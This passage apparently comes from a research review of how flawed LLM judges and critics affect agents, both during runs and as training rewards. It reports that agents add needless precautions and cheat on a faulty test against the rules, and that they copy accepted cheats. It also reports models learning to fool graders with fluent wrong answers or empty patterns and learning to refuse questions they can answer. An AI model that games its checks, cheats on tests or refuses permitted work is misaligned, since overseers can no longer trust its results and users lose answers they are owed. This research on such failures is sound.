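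The protocol also covers developers who check the results repeatedly and stop once they look decisive. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for a single look. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated the interval after every run, up to 3,000 runs, all the intervals contained the true rate in only 53.5% of the simulated audits. They instead use a confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals designed to be valid at every look. All the intervals in the sequence contained the true rate in 99.5% of the audits.

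This guarantee requires independently drawn tasks and an agent that does not change during the audit, so each new version needs its own audit. The main results come from simulations, and the researchers have not yet run the protocol on real agents with a live judge.

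## What wrong verdicts do to an agent during a run

An audit can correct a score after a run is over, but a verdict given during the run changes what the agent does next. The damage from a wrong verdict therefore depends on how the agent responds as well as on the judge.

Suppose an agent has written the correct `sum_even` program, and a reviewer wrongly tells it that the range leaves out *n*. The agent might run the program for *n* = 6, see that it returns 12, and keep it. Or it might change `n + 1` to `n + 2`. The new program still returns 12 for 6, but it also returns 12 for 5, where the right answer is 6. The agent might also give up, or add needless checks, which takes longer but breaks nothing.

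A permission gate has similar effects. Anthropic says that after a block, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. If the block was a mistake, the new approach only adds unnecessary work.

### When interrupting an agent helps

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, work out when a critic that interrupts an agent does more good than harm. They run the same tasks with and without the critic and calculate three rates:

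- *p*, the failure rate, is the share of tasks the agent fails without the critic.
- *r*, the recovery rate, is the share of those failures that become successes with the critic.
- *d*, the disruption rate, is the share of successes without the critic that become failures with it.

The critic changes the success rate by

p × r − (1 − p) × d

This is positive when p × r > (1 − p) × d. Adding p × d to both sides gives p × (r + d) > d, so the critic helps only if

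p > d / (r + d)

In a pilot on 50 simulated household tasks, the agent Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time. The recovery rate was about 12% and the disruption rate about 56%, so the threshold above which the critic should help was a failure rate of 0.56 / 0.68, or 82%. The agent's failure rate was above that threshold, and the critic raised its success rate by 4.7 points.

With the same *r* and *d*, an agent that failed only 30% of its tasks would lose about 36 points (0.3 × 0.12 − 0.7 × 0.56 = −0.356). This second case is only an illustration, because *r* and *d* vary by agent and task.

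Chance also affects both rates. If every run had an independent 10.7% chance of success, running the agent again would "disrupt" 89% of its successes and "recover" 11% of its failures. Chance may therefore explain some of the 56%, and an agent that reliably solves most of its tasks would probably lose a smaller share of its successes. The pilot was also small. Its figures are consistent with 16 successes in 150 runs, with 9 of those successes becoming failures, so *d* could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 77%.

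*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) reduces the role of chance by starting both runs from the same point partway through a task. It also warns that a small average gain can be the net result of many rescues and many harms.

For a critic that gives one verdict per run, each rate is the product of something the judge does and something the agent does:

r = P(judge rejects | run would fail) × P(agent then succeeds)

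d = P(judge rejects | run would succeed) × P(agent then fails)

GPT-5 mini rejected a median of 34% of coding agents' wrong patches and 13% of their right ones. At these rates, the threshold is 13% if the agent repairs half of the rejected wrong patches and breaks a fifth of the rejected right ones. If it repairs only a tenth of the rejected wrong patches, the threshold rises to 43%. A stronger agent has a lower *p*, which can fall below the threshold even if the judge gets no worse.

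### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Vasudev and colleagues trained a critic with 0.6 billion parameters to predict, from a step in a run, whether the run would fail. Its AUC was 0.94 on tasks it had not seen in training. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning that the action might lead to failure. The system could intervene up to three times per run.

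The researchers tried both methods, with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence. The last column gives the range across these four versions.

| Benchmark | Agent | Success without critic | Success with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (100 questions) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
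| GAIA (30 assistant tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld (202 household tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

Even with the least harmful version, MiniMax lost about 26 points on HotPotQA and 30 on GAIA. The largest gain, 2.8 points for Qwen on the household tasks, came from the best of four versions and was close to the smallest effect the experiment could detect, so the evidence of harm is much stronger than the evidence of benefit.

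Accurate prediction didn't prevent the harm because AUC measures how well a critic ranks runs, not how often it interrupts good ones. In one set of 100 HotPotQA runs, Qwen failed 42 tasks without the critic, yet the critic interrupted 78 runs at least three times, so at least 36 of those runs would have succeeded without it. The critic recovered 7 of the 42 failures and disrupted 11 of the 58 successes. At those rates, it would help only if Qwen's failure rate were above 53%, and the actual rate was 42%.

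Better timing of the interruptions made little difference. When the researchers interrupted Qwen at random, as often as the critic did, it succeeded on 49% of the questions. In the same comparison, it succeeded on 51% with the critic's interruptions and 57% with none, so most of the harm evidently came from the interruptions themselves.

Every disruption the researchers traced began in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. In one run, the question was which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent knew the answer, but the critic interrupted it and the agent began a search. The search triggered another interruption, and the agent eventually ran out of steps without answering. On HotPotQA, the share of MiniMax's runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

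Even with perfect prediction, interrupting only the runs that would otherwise fail would have raised success on HotPotQA by just an estimated 4 to 8 points, because the agents could not recover from most of their failures.

A critic with 14 billion parameters predicted failure no better than the smaller one, probably because the training data covered so few kinds of task. Its AUC was 0.905 with the same training settings and 0.927 with the best settings. The larger critic never interrupted an agent, so the experiment cannot show whether a more capable critic would do less harm.

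Vasudev and colleagues attribute the differences between agents to their recovery and disruption rates, but the pooled rates don't fit the reported success rates. For MiniMax, the paper lists 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions, which would leave its success rate almost unchanged. The condition still holds because it is simple arithmetic, but the pooled rates are too unreliable to use for planning.

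### Random and consistent mistakes

Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Critic Can Hurt*, tested critics of different strengths. Their agent searched for a good machine-learning model by trying 8 of 96 possible designs and keeping the best one. After each try, a language model assessed the results so far and chose the next design. They compared the agent with a search that chose designs at random.

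With Llama 3.1 8B as the critic, the search ended with a worse model than random search on 7 of 8 datasets. In the worst case, its AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.93 for random search. A 14-billion-parameter critic stayed within 0.012 of random search on all six datasets tested. But Llama 3.3 70B did worse than random search on five of the six, by up to 0.031, so more capable critics did not always do less harm.

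The researchers then added errors to a good search policy. Random errors did almost no harm, because the search keeps its best result and a bad suggestion wastes only one try. Errors that consistently led the search towards poor designs used up the whole budget. A judge's systematic errors could similarly do more damage during a run than an equal number of random ones.

Random search was already within 0.008 of the best possible result, so the critics could improve on it only slightly. The harm largely disappeared when the search had 20 tries and 250 designs. The same model call both criticised the results and chose the next design, so the experiment is weaker evidence about a critic that only advises.

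### Telling the agent what is wrong

A bare rejection doesn't tell the agent what to change. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) tested whether naming the fault would help. A simulated user left out details such as a travel date, and the agent, Qwen3-4B, often made them up. A detector that read the model's internal states blocked calls containing invented details. The agent learned only that the system had blocked a hallucination in one condition, while in the other the message named the invented detail.

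| | No blocking | Generic block | Specific feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent recovered after a block | – | 23.9% | 37.0% |
| Average failed retries | – | 1.47 | 1.06 |
| Correct calls blocked | – | 9.4% | 2.9% |
| Required details supplied correctly | 54.8% | 41.9% | 54.4% |
| Conversations that succeeded | 16.4% | 20.3% | 22.1% |

Both conditions used the same detector, so the drop in false blocks probably came from the agent making fewer confused retries. Even with specific feedback, the agent failed to recover in 63% of the conversations where the detector intervened. On unfamiliar tools, recovery rose from 20.0% to 29.3%, but hardly any conversations succeeded in either condition.

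A more detailed warning helps only if the details are correct. Vasudev and colleagues replaced their generic warning with a run-specific explanation written by the agent's own model. Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its 57.0% without the critic, and MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. The critic had supplied only a probability of failure, so the model had to guess what was wrong.

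Specific but wrong advice can greatly reduce an agent's success rate. *XYEval* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) added a plausible but mistaken suggestion to each task, such as the wrong cause of a bug. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate on SWE-bench Verified fell from 90.0% to 75.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's on command-line tasks from 67.4% to 36.0%. The agents received these suggestions before starting work, so an agent that already had a tested solution might resist them better.

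Detailed feedback can also teach the agent to satisfy the judge instead of completing the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes this risk in a system that returns the judge's reasons to the agent for up to three attempts.

*Wink* (2026) reports that coding agents recovered in 90.9% of runs with a single correction. But runs where the first correction failed would often receive another, which excluded them from this figure. A language model judged whether the agent had recovered by looking at the 15 steps after the correction, so the figure does not measure how many tasks succeeded or how much correct work the corrections disrupted.

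### False complaints about correct work

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on false criticism. Simulated users and reviewers complained about correct work by five Gemini models, usually without naming a failing case. The table shows how often the agents made a needless edit or broke correct work.

| Model | Needless edit during coding | Correct requirement broken after review of a patch | Correct report broken |
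|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | – | 21.2% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56.0% | 17.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75.0% | 9.1% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 4.0 Argon | 57.9% | – | 0% |

Agents edited correct code after more than half of the false complaints, but most edits broke nothing. In the coding sessions, 3.8 Flash broke a correct requirement after 5.0% of the false complaints and Argon after 7.9%. Hidden tests checked whether the reviewed patches were correct, so the third column is the best estimate of the damage to finished code. The report figures cover only 15 drafts per model.

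Bui also asked the models whether each requirement was met, before and after a complaint. The complaint lowered their confidence by about the same amount whether or not the code was right. The models treated the complaint as evidence, even though it contained no information about what was wrong.

Some of the damage may come from continued editing rather than from the criticism. *Termination Lag* (2026) found that coding agents often keep working after they have produced a correct patch. Depending on the model and benchmark, the patch stayed correct to the end in 61% to 96% of runs. In many of the others, the agent broke the patch and then repaired it. In the remaining 1% to 8%, the agent had reached a correct patch but ended without one.

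An outdated bug report is also a false complaint. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of bugs that developers had already fixed. The agents changed the code in 35% to 65% of cases, sometimes even after recognising that the bug was gone. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason made no clear difference.

Telling GPT-5.4 mini to reproduce the bug first, and to leave the code alone if the bug was already fixed, raised its share of correct decisions not to edit from 60.5% to 88.5%. But the same instruction made agents too passive when a bug was only partly fixed. GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left the code alone in 93.6% of these cases, up from 77.3%.

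In Bui's remedy, the agent records its claims, the checks behind them and its confidence before reading any feedback. If it was confident and the complaint is vague, it keeps the work and asks which case failed. If the complaint is specific, the agent checks it. When agents recorded only their claims and confidence, the share of correct requirements broken after patch review fell to between 0% and 9.1%, although 3.6 Flash passed slightly fewer tasks overall.

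Without a record, false complaints led agents to break 54.7% of correct reports across the five models. Writing the record before reading the complaint reduced this to 12.0%, but writing it afterward reduced it only to 45.3%. With the record, agents still fixed 23 of the 25 reports that were wrong, compared with 24 without it.

These complaints were mostly short and vague. A judge that invents a detailed bug might persuade the agent more easily, or might give the agent a claim it can test and disprove. The experiments do not show which effect is stronger.

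### Needless precautions

A false warning might also lead an agent to add unnecessary safeguards, but agents often do this without a judge. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 200 pairs of coding tasks. In one task of each pair, the instructions or files contained a fact that made a precaution unnecessary. For example, a backup is pointless if the user can regenerate the file.

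Even with that fact present, the agents took needless precautions in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs, depending on the model. The average was 24.2%, compared with 48.4% for the same kinds of precaution when the fact was missing. Ability does not seem to explain the differences between models, since Claude Opus 5 completed 96.8% of the tasks that included the fact but had the highest rate of needless precautions.

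Nearly all the runs with needless precautions still passed their tests, but experienced developers said they would accept 38% of these successful runs unchanged, compared with 78% of successful runs that had no needless precautions.

No judge criticised the agents while they worked, so the study does not show that judges cause this behaviour. But because it can occur without criticism, a developer who sees needless checks in a reviewed agent's code cannot assume the reviewer caused them. Running the same tasks with and without the reviewer would show how much the reviewer adds to the behaviour.

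### When the check accepts a cheat

A false acceptance leaves the error in place, and other agents may copy it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code failed it. The rules forbade writing code just to pass that test and required agents to report any task they could not complete as specified.

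When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, where a program labelled each piece of code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These agents all used gpt-5.6-luna. In a separate experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, a single accepted cheat raised this model's cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The rate rose from 9% to 86% with gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

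The starting rate of 44% is high because the instructions stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That sentence alone led many agents to cheat even when the record was empty.

Agents may take the accepted cheat as permission, but it also shows them how to pass a test that correct code cannot pass. Both probably contribute to the copying. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so the acceptance had an effect, but most agents still copied the code.

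The false acceptances came from a faulty test, not a language-model judge. When Vaid used a language model as the reviewer, the model approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. One sentence in the instructions could raise cheating to 44% without any example, so it is hard to tell how much of the 34% came from seeing the rejected code.

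Warnings worked better before the system had accepted the cheat. When an honest agent warned its teammates about the faulty test, 20% cheated when the cheat was unlabeled in the record, and 82% cheated when it was marked as accepted.

The effect also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared.

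## What an agent learns when a flawed judge supplies the reward

A wrong verdict given during a run mainly affects that run, but one used as a training reward changes the model and so affects later tasks too.

### How a verdict becomes a habit

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and a training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Most of the studies below use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model attempts the same task several times, often eight, and the program compares each reward with the rest of the group:

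advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and only one answer is right. The judge rejects the right answer and accepts one of the seven wrong ones. The accepted wrong answer gets an advantage of about +2.5, and the right answer gets −0.35, the same as the six rejected wrong answers.

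If the judge gives the same verdict to all eight of the model's answers to a question, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The judge can reward only what the model already produces, so its flaws affect training only if the model's answers trigger them.

### Rising acceptance without rising accuracy

Judge exploitation occurs when training raises the judge's acceptance rate without a matching rise in correct work. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, produced it on school mathematics problems, using Qwen3-4B both to answer the problems and to judge its own answers. Zhou trained the model with DPO (direct preference optimization), which makes the accepted answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The model had to answer in a fixed format with its long reasoning turned off, which kept its accuracy low.

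The table gives results on 1,319 problems that were not in the training set.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were right | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepted | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Judge's Youden index | 0.31 | 0.06 |

As a control, Zhou rewarded answers that matched the reference answer and kept everything else the same. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the difference between judged and true accuracy hardly changed. The inflation therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not from the training method.

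Judges that had played no part in training also accepted more of the model's wrong answers afterwards, so the model had not just found a quirk of its own judging. The acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 76% to 92% for Gemma 3 12B and from 57% to 77% for Qwen3-14B. The accepted wrong answers were tidy but contained arithmetic errors, and they were shorter on average than before training.

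Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of the problems when it reasoned freely, so lack of ability does not explain its failure as a judge. When told to recompute the answer, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in a smaller sample. When it had to write its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. Seeing a finished answer evidently kept the judge from using its ability to solve the problem. Making the judge answer first works only if it can solve the task, and on programming problems it made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse.

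There is a limit to how far exploitation can inflate a score. If *p* is the true success rate, *A* the acceptance rate on right work and *F* the acceptance rate on wrong work, then

judged success rate − true success rate = F × (1 − p) − (1 − A) × p

The inflation cannot exceed 1 − p, the share of work that is wrong. In the experiment above, the limit was 79 points and the inflation reached about 74. When Zhou let the models reason at length, they started at 76% to 88% accuracy, and the inflation was only 9 to 13 points.

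A strong agent therefore can't inflate its score much on tasks that it mostly solves. But the judge can still accept a large share of the agent's remaining wrong answers. In one of the high-accuracy experiments, it accepted 54% of them after training. The agent can inflate its score much more on tasks at the edge of its ability.

Exploitation occurred in three of five training runs that used Gemma 3 12B as both model and judge.

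### Twelve pairings of judge and model

Wang trained the two small Qwen models described earlier, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on verdicts from separate, fixed judges. All 12 pairings used school mathematics without reference answers, and the table shows five of them. The judge's threshold was set to accept 80% of right answers at the start. The last column shows how many wrong answers passed that threshold at the start and late in training.

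| Judge | Model in training | Judge's AUC at the start | Accuracy, start and step 150 | Wrong answers accepted, start and late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 61% → 43% | 56% → 98% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 61% → 59% | 36% → 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 61% → 61% | 22% → 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 33% → 33% | 16% → 47% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 33% → 2% | 43% → 99% |

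In all 11 pairings where Wang recorded acceptance, the judge came to accept more of the model's answers to unseen problems. The largest average gain in accuracy at any point in training was 3.7 points, which is about what chance would produce with 200 test problems.

Wang ran the same training with correctness as the reward to test whether the models would have improved with a perfect judge. The larger model gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges' verdicts explain its earlier lack of progress. The smaller model gained 2.2 points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9), and it may have been unable to learn much from this short training under any reward.

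Accuracy on the training attempts made the improvement look larger, rising from 51% to 74% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with the 3-billion-parameter judge. But models in training answer with some randomness. When Wang tested the same model on unseen problems after 50 steps, accuracy with random sampling had risen by 23 points, while accuracy without randomness had risen by only 3.5 points, which is within the margin of error. The model had mostly become more consistent in giving answers it already favoured. That has some value, but a developer watching the training log could mistake it for new ability.

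The wrong answers that passed were fluent. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model calculated each number correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer.

### Does the gap or the judge's skill set the pace?

In Kenton and colleagues' view, the gap in skill between agent and judge drives exploitation. Another view is that only the judge's own skill matters. Wang tested the two views by comparing pairings of agent and judge for which they predict different results.

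In one comparison, the 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over the 0.5-billion-parameter model than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both by parameter count and by Wang's combined measure of AUC and accuracy. Yet half of the wrong answers that the 3-billion-parameter judge would once have rejected were passing after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7-billion-parameter judge. If the size of the lead determined how quickly this happened, the 3-billion-parameter judge should have taken at least as long. A second comparison gave the same result.

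Across all 12 pairings, the final depth of exploitation had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with the gap (−0.80 to 0.34). This suggests that the judge's AUC predicts depth better than the gap does, but the difference between the two correlations is not clearly distinguishable from zero. Neither the AUC nor the gap was clearly correlated with the speed of exploitation.

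A more serious limit is that only one judge, Qwen3-0.6B, was smaller than the model it graded, and it solved almost as many problems as that model, so the pairing hardly tested a weak judge against a strong model. Exploitation developed about as quickly with Qwen3-0.6B as with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Both judges ended up accepting nearly every wrong answer, so the final severity of exploitation could not differ much between them.

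Kenton and colleagues found that agents exploited a weaker judge faster. But using a weaker judge both lowered the judge's skill and widened its gap with the agent, so the dispute over which of the two matters remains open for weaker models judging stronger agents.

AUC also doesn't fully measure how well a judge resists exploitation. Qwen3-0.6B and Llama 3.2 3B had nearly the same AUC on the larger model's answers, yet Qwen3-0.6B was exploited more deeply and in about half as many steps.

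### Predicting which flaw a model will exploit

A judge can have many flaws, and a model may learn to exploit only some of them during training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested whether a developer can predict which flaw a model will exploit first. The study covered 14 kinds of empty answer that some judges accept, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:", or a bare claim that the answer is correct. These judges had the reference answer, so even judges that don't have to work out the answer themselves can have such flaws.

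The prediction multiplies two rates, both measured before training:

exposure = (share of the model's answers that show the pattern) × (share of those that the judge accepts)

Suppose a model writes "{" in 2% of its answers and "Thought process:" in 0.5%. As a judge, Qwen2.5-7B accepts "{" 69% of the time and "Thought process:" 86% of the time. With 256 answers per training step, it rewards "{" about 3.5 times per step and "Thought process:" about 1.1 times. The model should therefore learn to exploit "{" first, even though the judge is more likely to accept "Thought process:" when it appears.

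Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in 36 main runs with seven judges. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 runs, and the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in 6 of these runs and was the model's most common pattern in only 2. In six further runs, designed so that exposure and one of the other two measures would predict different patterns, exposure correctly predicted the pattern exploited first every time.

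The prediction covers only the start of training. In four runs, the model first exploited a pattern other than the one the judge accepted most readily. In three of those runs, the more readily accepted pattern later took over. Blocking one pattern with a fixed rule did not protect the judge from exploitation, because the model switched to another pattern or kept using the one it already favoured.

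A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to its risk of being exploited. R1-Distill-Verifier judged ordinary answers with 97.9% accuracy but was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems. Its developers had built it from a model with 93.3% accuracy, which was exploited in one of three runs.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. On these, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of early answers, so an accepted empty answer earned far more than its group's average reward and had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, they accepted nearly two thirds, and the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8. The two sets of problems came from partly different sources, which could also explain some of the difference in exploitation, but the larger advantage on hard problems is good reason to expect it.

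Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model contained one of these patterns, so the researchers first trained that model to produce them. In three comparison runs without this initial training, no exploitation occurred within 300 training steps.

A model can find fluent wrong answers without such help. At the start of Wang's training with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and judge, about half of the model's answers were wrong, and 56% of those passed the judge's threshold. More than a quarter of all answers were therefore wrong but still passed, compared with around 1% for a typical winning pattern in the loophole experiments. Fluent errors are not a single pattern, but the comparison suggests why a model would find them first.

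### Judge accuracy and the agent that results

Mathematics answers are far simpler than an agent's actions. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter phone agent on Android tasks, with rewards from either a rule-based checker or one of three language models. The table gives each agent's best success rate during training, averaged over three runs.

| Source of reward | Accuracy against human labels | Success on easy tasks | Success on all 116 tasks |
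|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

More accurate judges produced better agents. A ground-truth checker also scored the finished agents. This may favour the agent trained on the rule-based checker, but it can't explain how the other three agents ranked.

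GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B were equally accurate but made different errors. When GPT-5.2 accepted a run, it was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 80.2% for Qwen. The agent trained on GPT-5.2's verdicts did slightly better than the one trained on Qwen's, which is consistent with the idea that false acceptances do more damage in training than false rejections. But this is weak evidence, because the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training. All three judges were probably more capable than the agent, so the experiment does not test a judge weaker than the agent it trains.

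A less accurate judge is sometimes more useful for training. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on open-ended medical and scientific questions. Judges checked each answer against a list of criteria, giving either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. Ratings led to better models in 10 of 16 comparisons, including 7 of the 8 with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, even though GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate when giving ratings than verdicts.

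The likely reason is that ratings produce fewer ties, and ties give GRPO no training signal. However, many of the improvements were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. GPT-OSS-120B scored the trained models and, as another language model, may share some of the training judge's preferences.

The same study compared checking criteria one at a time with checking them all together, which takes less compute. The combined check made judges less accurate in 7 of 8 settings, and training with it produced better models in only 6 of 16 comparisons. It also made the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, more lenient, especially on criteria early in the list.

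### Eleven rejected answers and a lost category

A model can learn from false rejections to stop doing something it does well. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know". Answering therefore had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the grader would accept the answer more than half the time. The study covers 814 training runs with many different graders, each on 750 questions.

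The judge, Qwen3.5-9B, was too lenient at its usual threshold to train Llama to be cautious. Llama hardly ever said "I don't know" and gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when the reward came from an answer key. The researchers therefore made the threshold stricter, until the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

At that setting, the judge accepted only answers that scored above 0.98. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because that answer scored 0.96. Llama correctly answered 12 of the 17 training questions that asked for the capital of a former state, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers.

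Before training, Llama knew the capitals of 187 former states that were not in the training questions. After training, it refused to name 98% of those capitals, compared with 1% of the capitals it knew for present-day countries.

| Source of reward | Qwen: known former capitals refused | Llama: known former capitals refused |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, usual threshold | 0% | 0% |
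| Qwen3.5-9B, accepting 50% of answers | 15% | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, accepting 35% of answers | 82% | 98% |
| Answer key with random rejections, similar overall refusal rate | 19% | 50% |
| Majority of five judges, accepting 35% of answers | 85% | 95% |
| Model's own vote | 9% | 11% |

Llama could still answer most of the questions about former capitals that it had refused. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94% of them correctly.

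In the row with random rejections, strictness alone, with no bias against any kind of question, made Llama lose half of these capitals. The judge's particular doubts account for the rest of the loss and explain why Llama kept the present-day capitals.

### Editing the verdicts by hand

Former capitals might be easy to give up whatever the judge does, so Yue and Vance tested whether the 12 verdicts caused the loss. They copied another judge's rejections into a fixed list and trained on it with no judge involved. They then changed only the verdicts on the 12 correct answers about former states.

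| Of the 12 correct answers, number rejected | Qwen: known former capitals refused | Llama: known former capitals refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 31% |
| 4 | 41% | 85% |
| 8 | 81% | 91% |
| 12 | 76% | 97% |

Each figure is the average of only two runs, and some pairs differed widely. When none of the 12 were rejected, one Llama run refused 9% of the capitals and the other refused 54%. Still, every run with all 12 rejected lost more than every run with none rejected.

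The result was even clearer with a more lenient list, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did. The researchers ran two versions of this list with Llama, three times each. Llama refused 5% of the former capitals on average when the list accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when it rejected all 12. The rest of the list stayed the same, so the 12 verdicts must have caused the difference.

The trained model was often more extreme than its judge. Llama refused 62% to 95% of the former capitals that its own strict judge would have accepted, depending on the judge. One reason is the way the reward adds up. If the judge accepts 13% of answers about former states and 86% of answers about present-day ones, a model that can't tell which individual answers will be accepted gets the most reward by refusing every question about former states and answering every question about present-day ones.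 This explains the direction of the effect but not its size, since it failed to predict the differences between judges.

### Why single wrong verdicts did not spread

In this study, a judge's false acceptances of particular answers had almost no effect on new questions. On the training questions, a judge accepted its own model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but the difference fell to 3 points on new questions.

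To check this with errors that followed no pattern, Yue and Vance built a grader that rewarded 35% of wrong answers, chosen by an arbitrary code calculated from each question and answer. After training, the grader rewarded 83% to 85% of the models' wrong answers to the training questions but only 35% to 36% of their wrong answers to new questions, about what chance would give. The models had memorised which wrong answers earned a reward in training.

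A model can apply a lesson to a new question only if it can recognise from the question that the lesson applies. For example, it can see that a question is about a former state, but it can't see an arbitrary code. When the researchers rejected most correct answers to eight recognisable types of question, about 80% of the effect carried over to new questions. When they instead rejected answers to a random half of the questions of every type, almost none of the effect carried over.

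Models can also learn the form of the answers that a grader rewards. In all eight runs, a grader that rewarded long wrong answers made models give longer answers to new questions.

This may explain why false acceptances did spread in Zhou's and Wang's experiments. Their models wrote out solutions, and a model can use a confident, tidy style on any problem. Yue and Vance let their models write only a few words, which left little style to learn. Yue and Vance also used a penalty that kept the models close to their original behaviour, while Wang did not. In two Llama runs with a lenient judge and no penalty, accuracy on new questions fell from about 75% to 39%. The finding that single false acceptances stay local therefore depends partly on how the researchers trained the models.

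### Why accuracy and refusal rates hid the loss

The lost category did not show up in the two figures a developer would normally monitor, how often the model answers and how often it is right. Per 100 new questions, models trained by the strict judges withheld 25.5 answers that they knew, while models trained with random rejections, at the same overall refusal rate, withheld 26.6. The strict judges had shifted refusals toward certain kinds of question and away from others without increasing the total.

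Even at settings that looked sensible, the models had begun to refuse questions they could answer. When Yue and Vance set two of the judges to accept as many of Llama's answers as the answer key did, the models earned nearly as much true reward as with lenient judges and gave about a third as many wrong answers. They refused only about a quarter of all questions, but they refused 42% and 38% of the former-capital questions they knew the answers to.

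The effect extended beyond capitals. On new questions of the form "In what country is X?", Llama refused to give 83% of the answers it had reliably given before training. The figure was 42% with random rejections and 3% with the answer key.

One check is to have the judge score the untrained model's most consistent answers and count the rejections for each kind of question. With the strictest judges, the kinds of question with more rejections tended to be the ones Llama later refused more often, with a rank correlation of 0.65. At the more lenient setting the correlation was only 0.14, so the check can miss a loss there. The check also depends on sorting the questions into narrow enough categories. For example, questions about capitals had few rejections overall because most of the capitals belonged to familiar countries.

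### Juries, better judges and the model's own vote

A majority vote of five judges did not prevent the loss, because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers. At the 35% setting, the majority rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct training answers.

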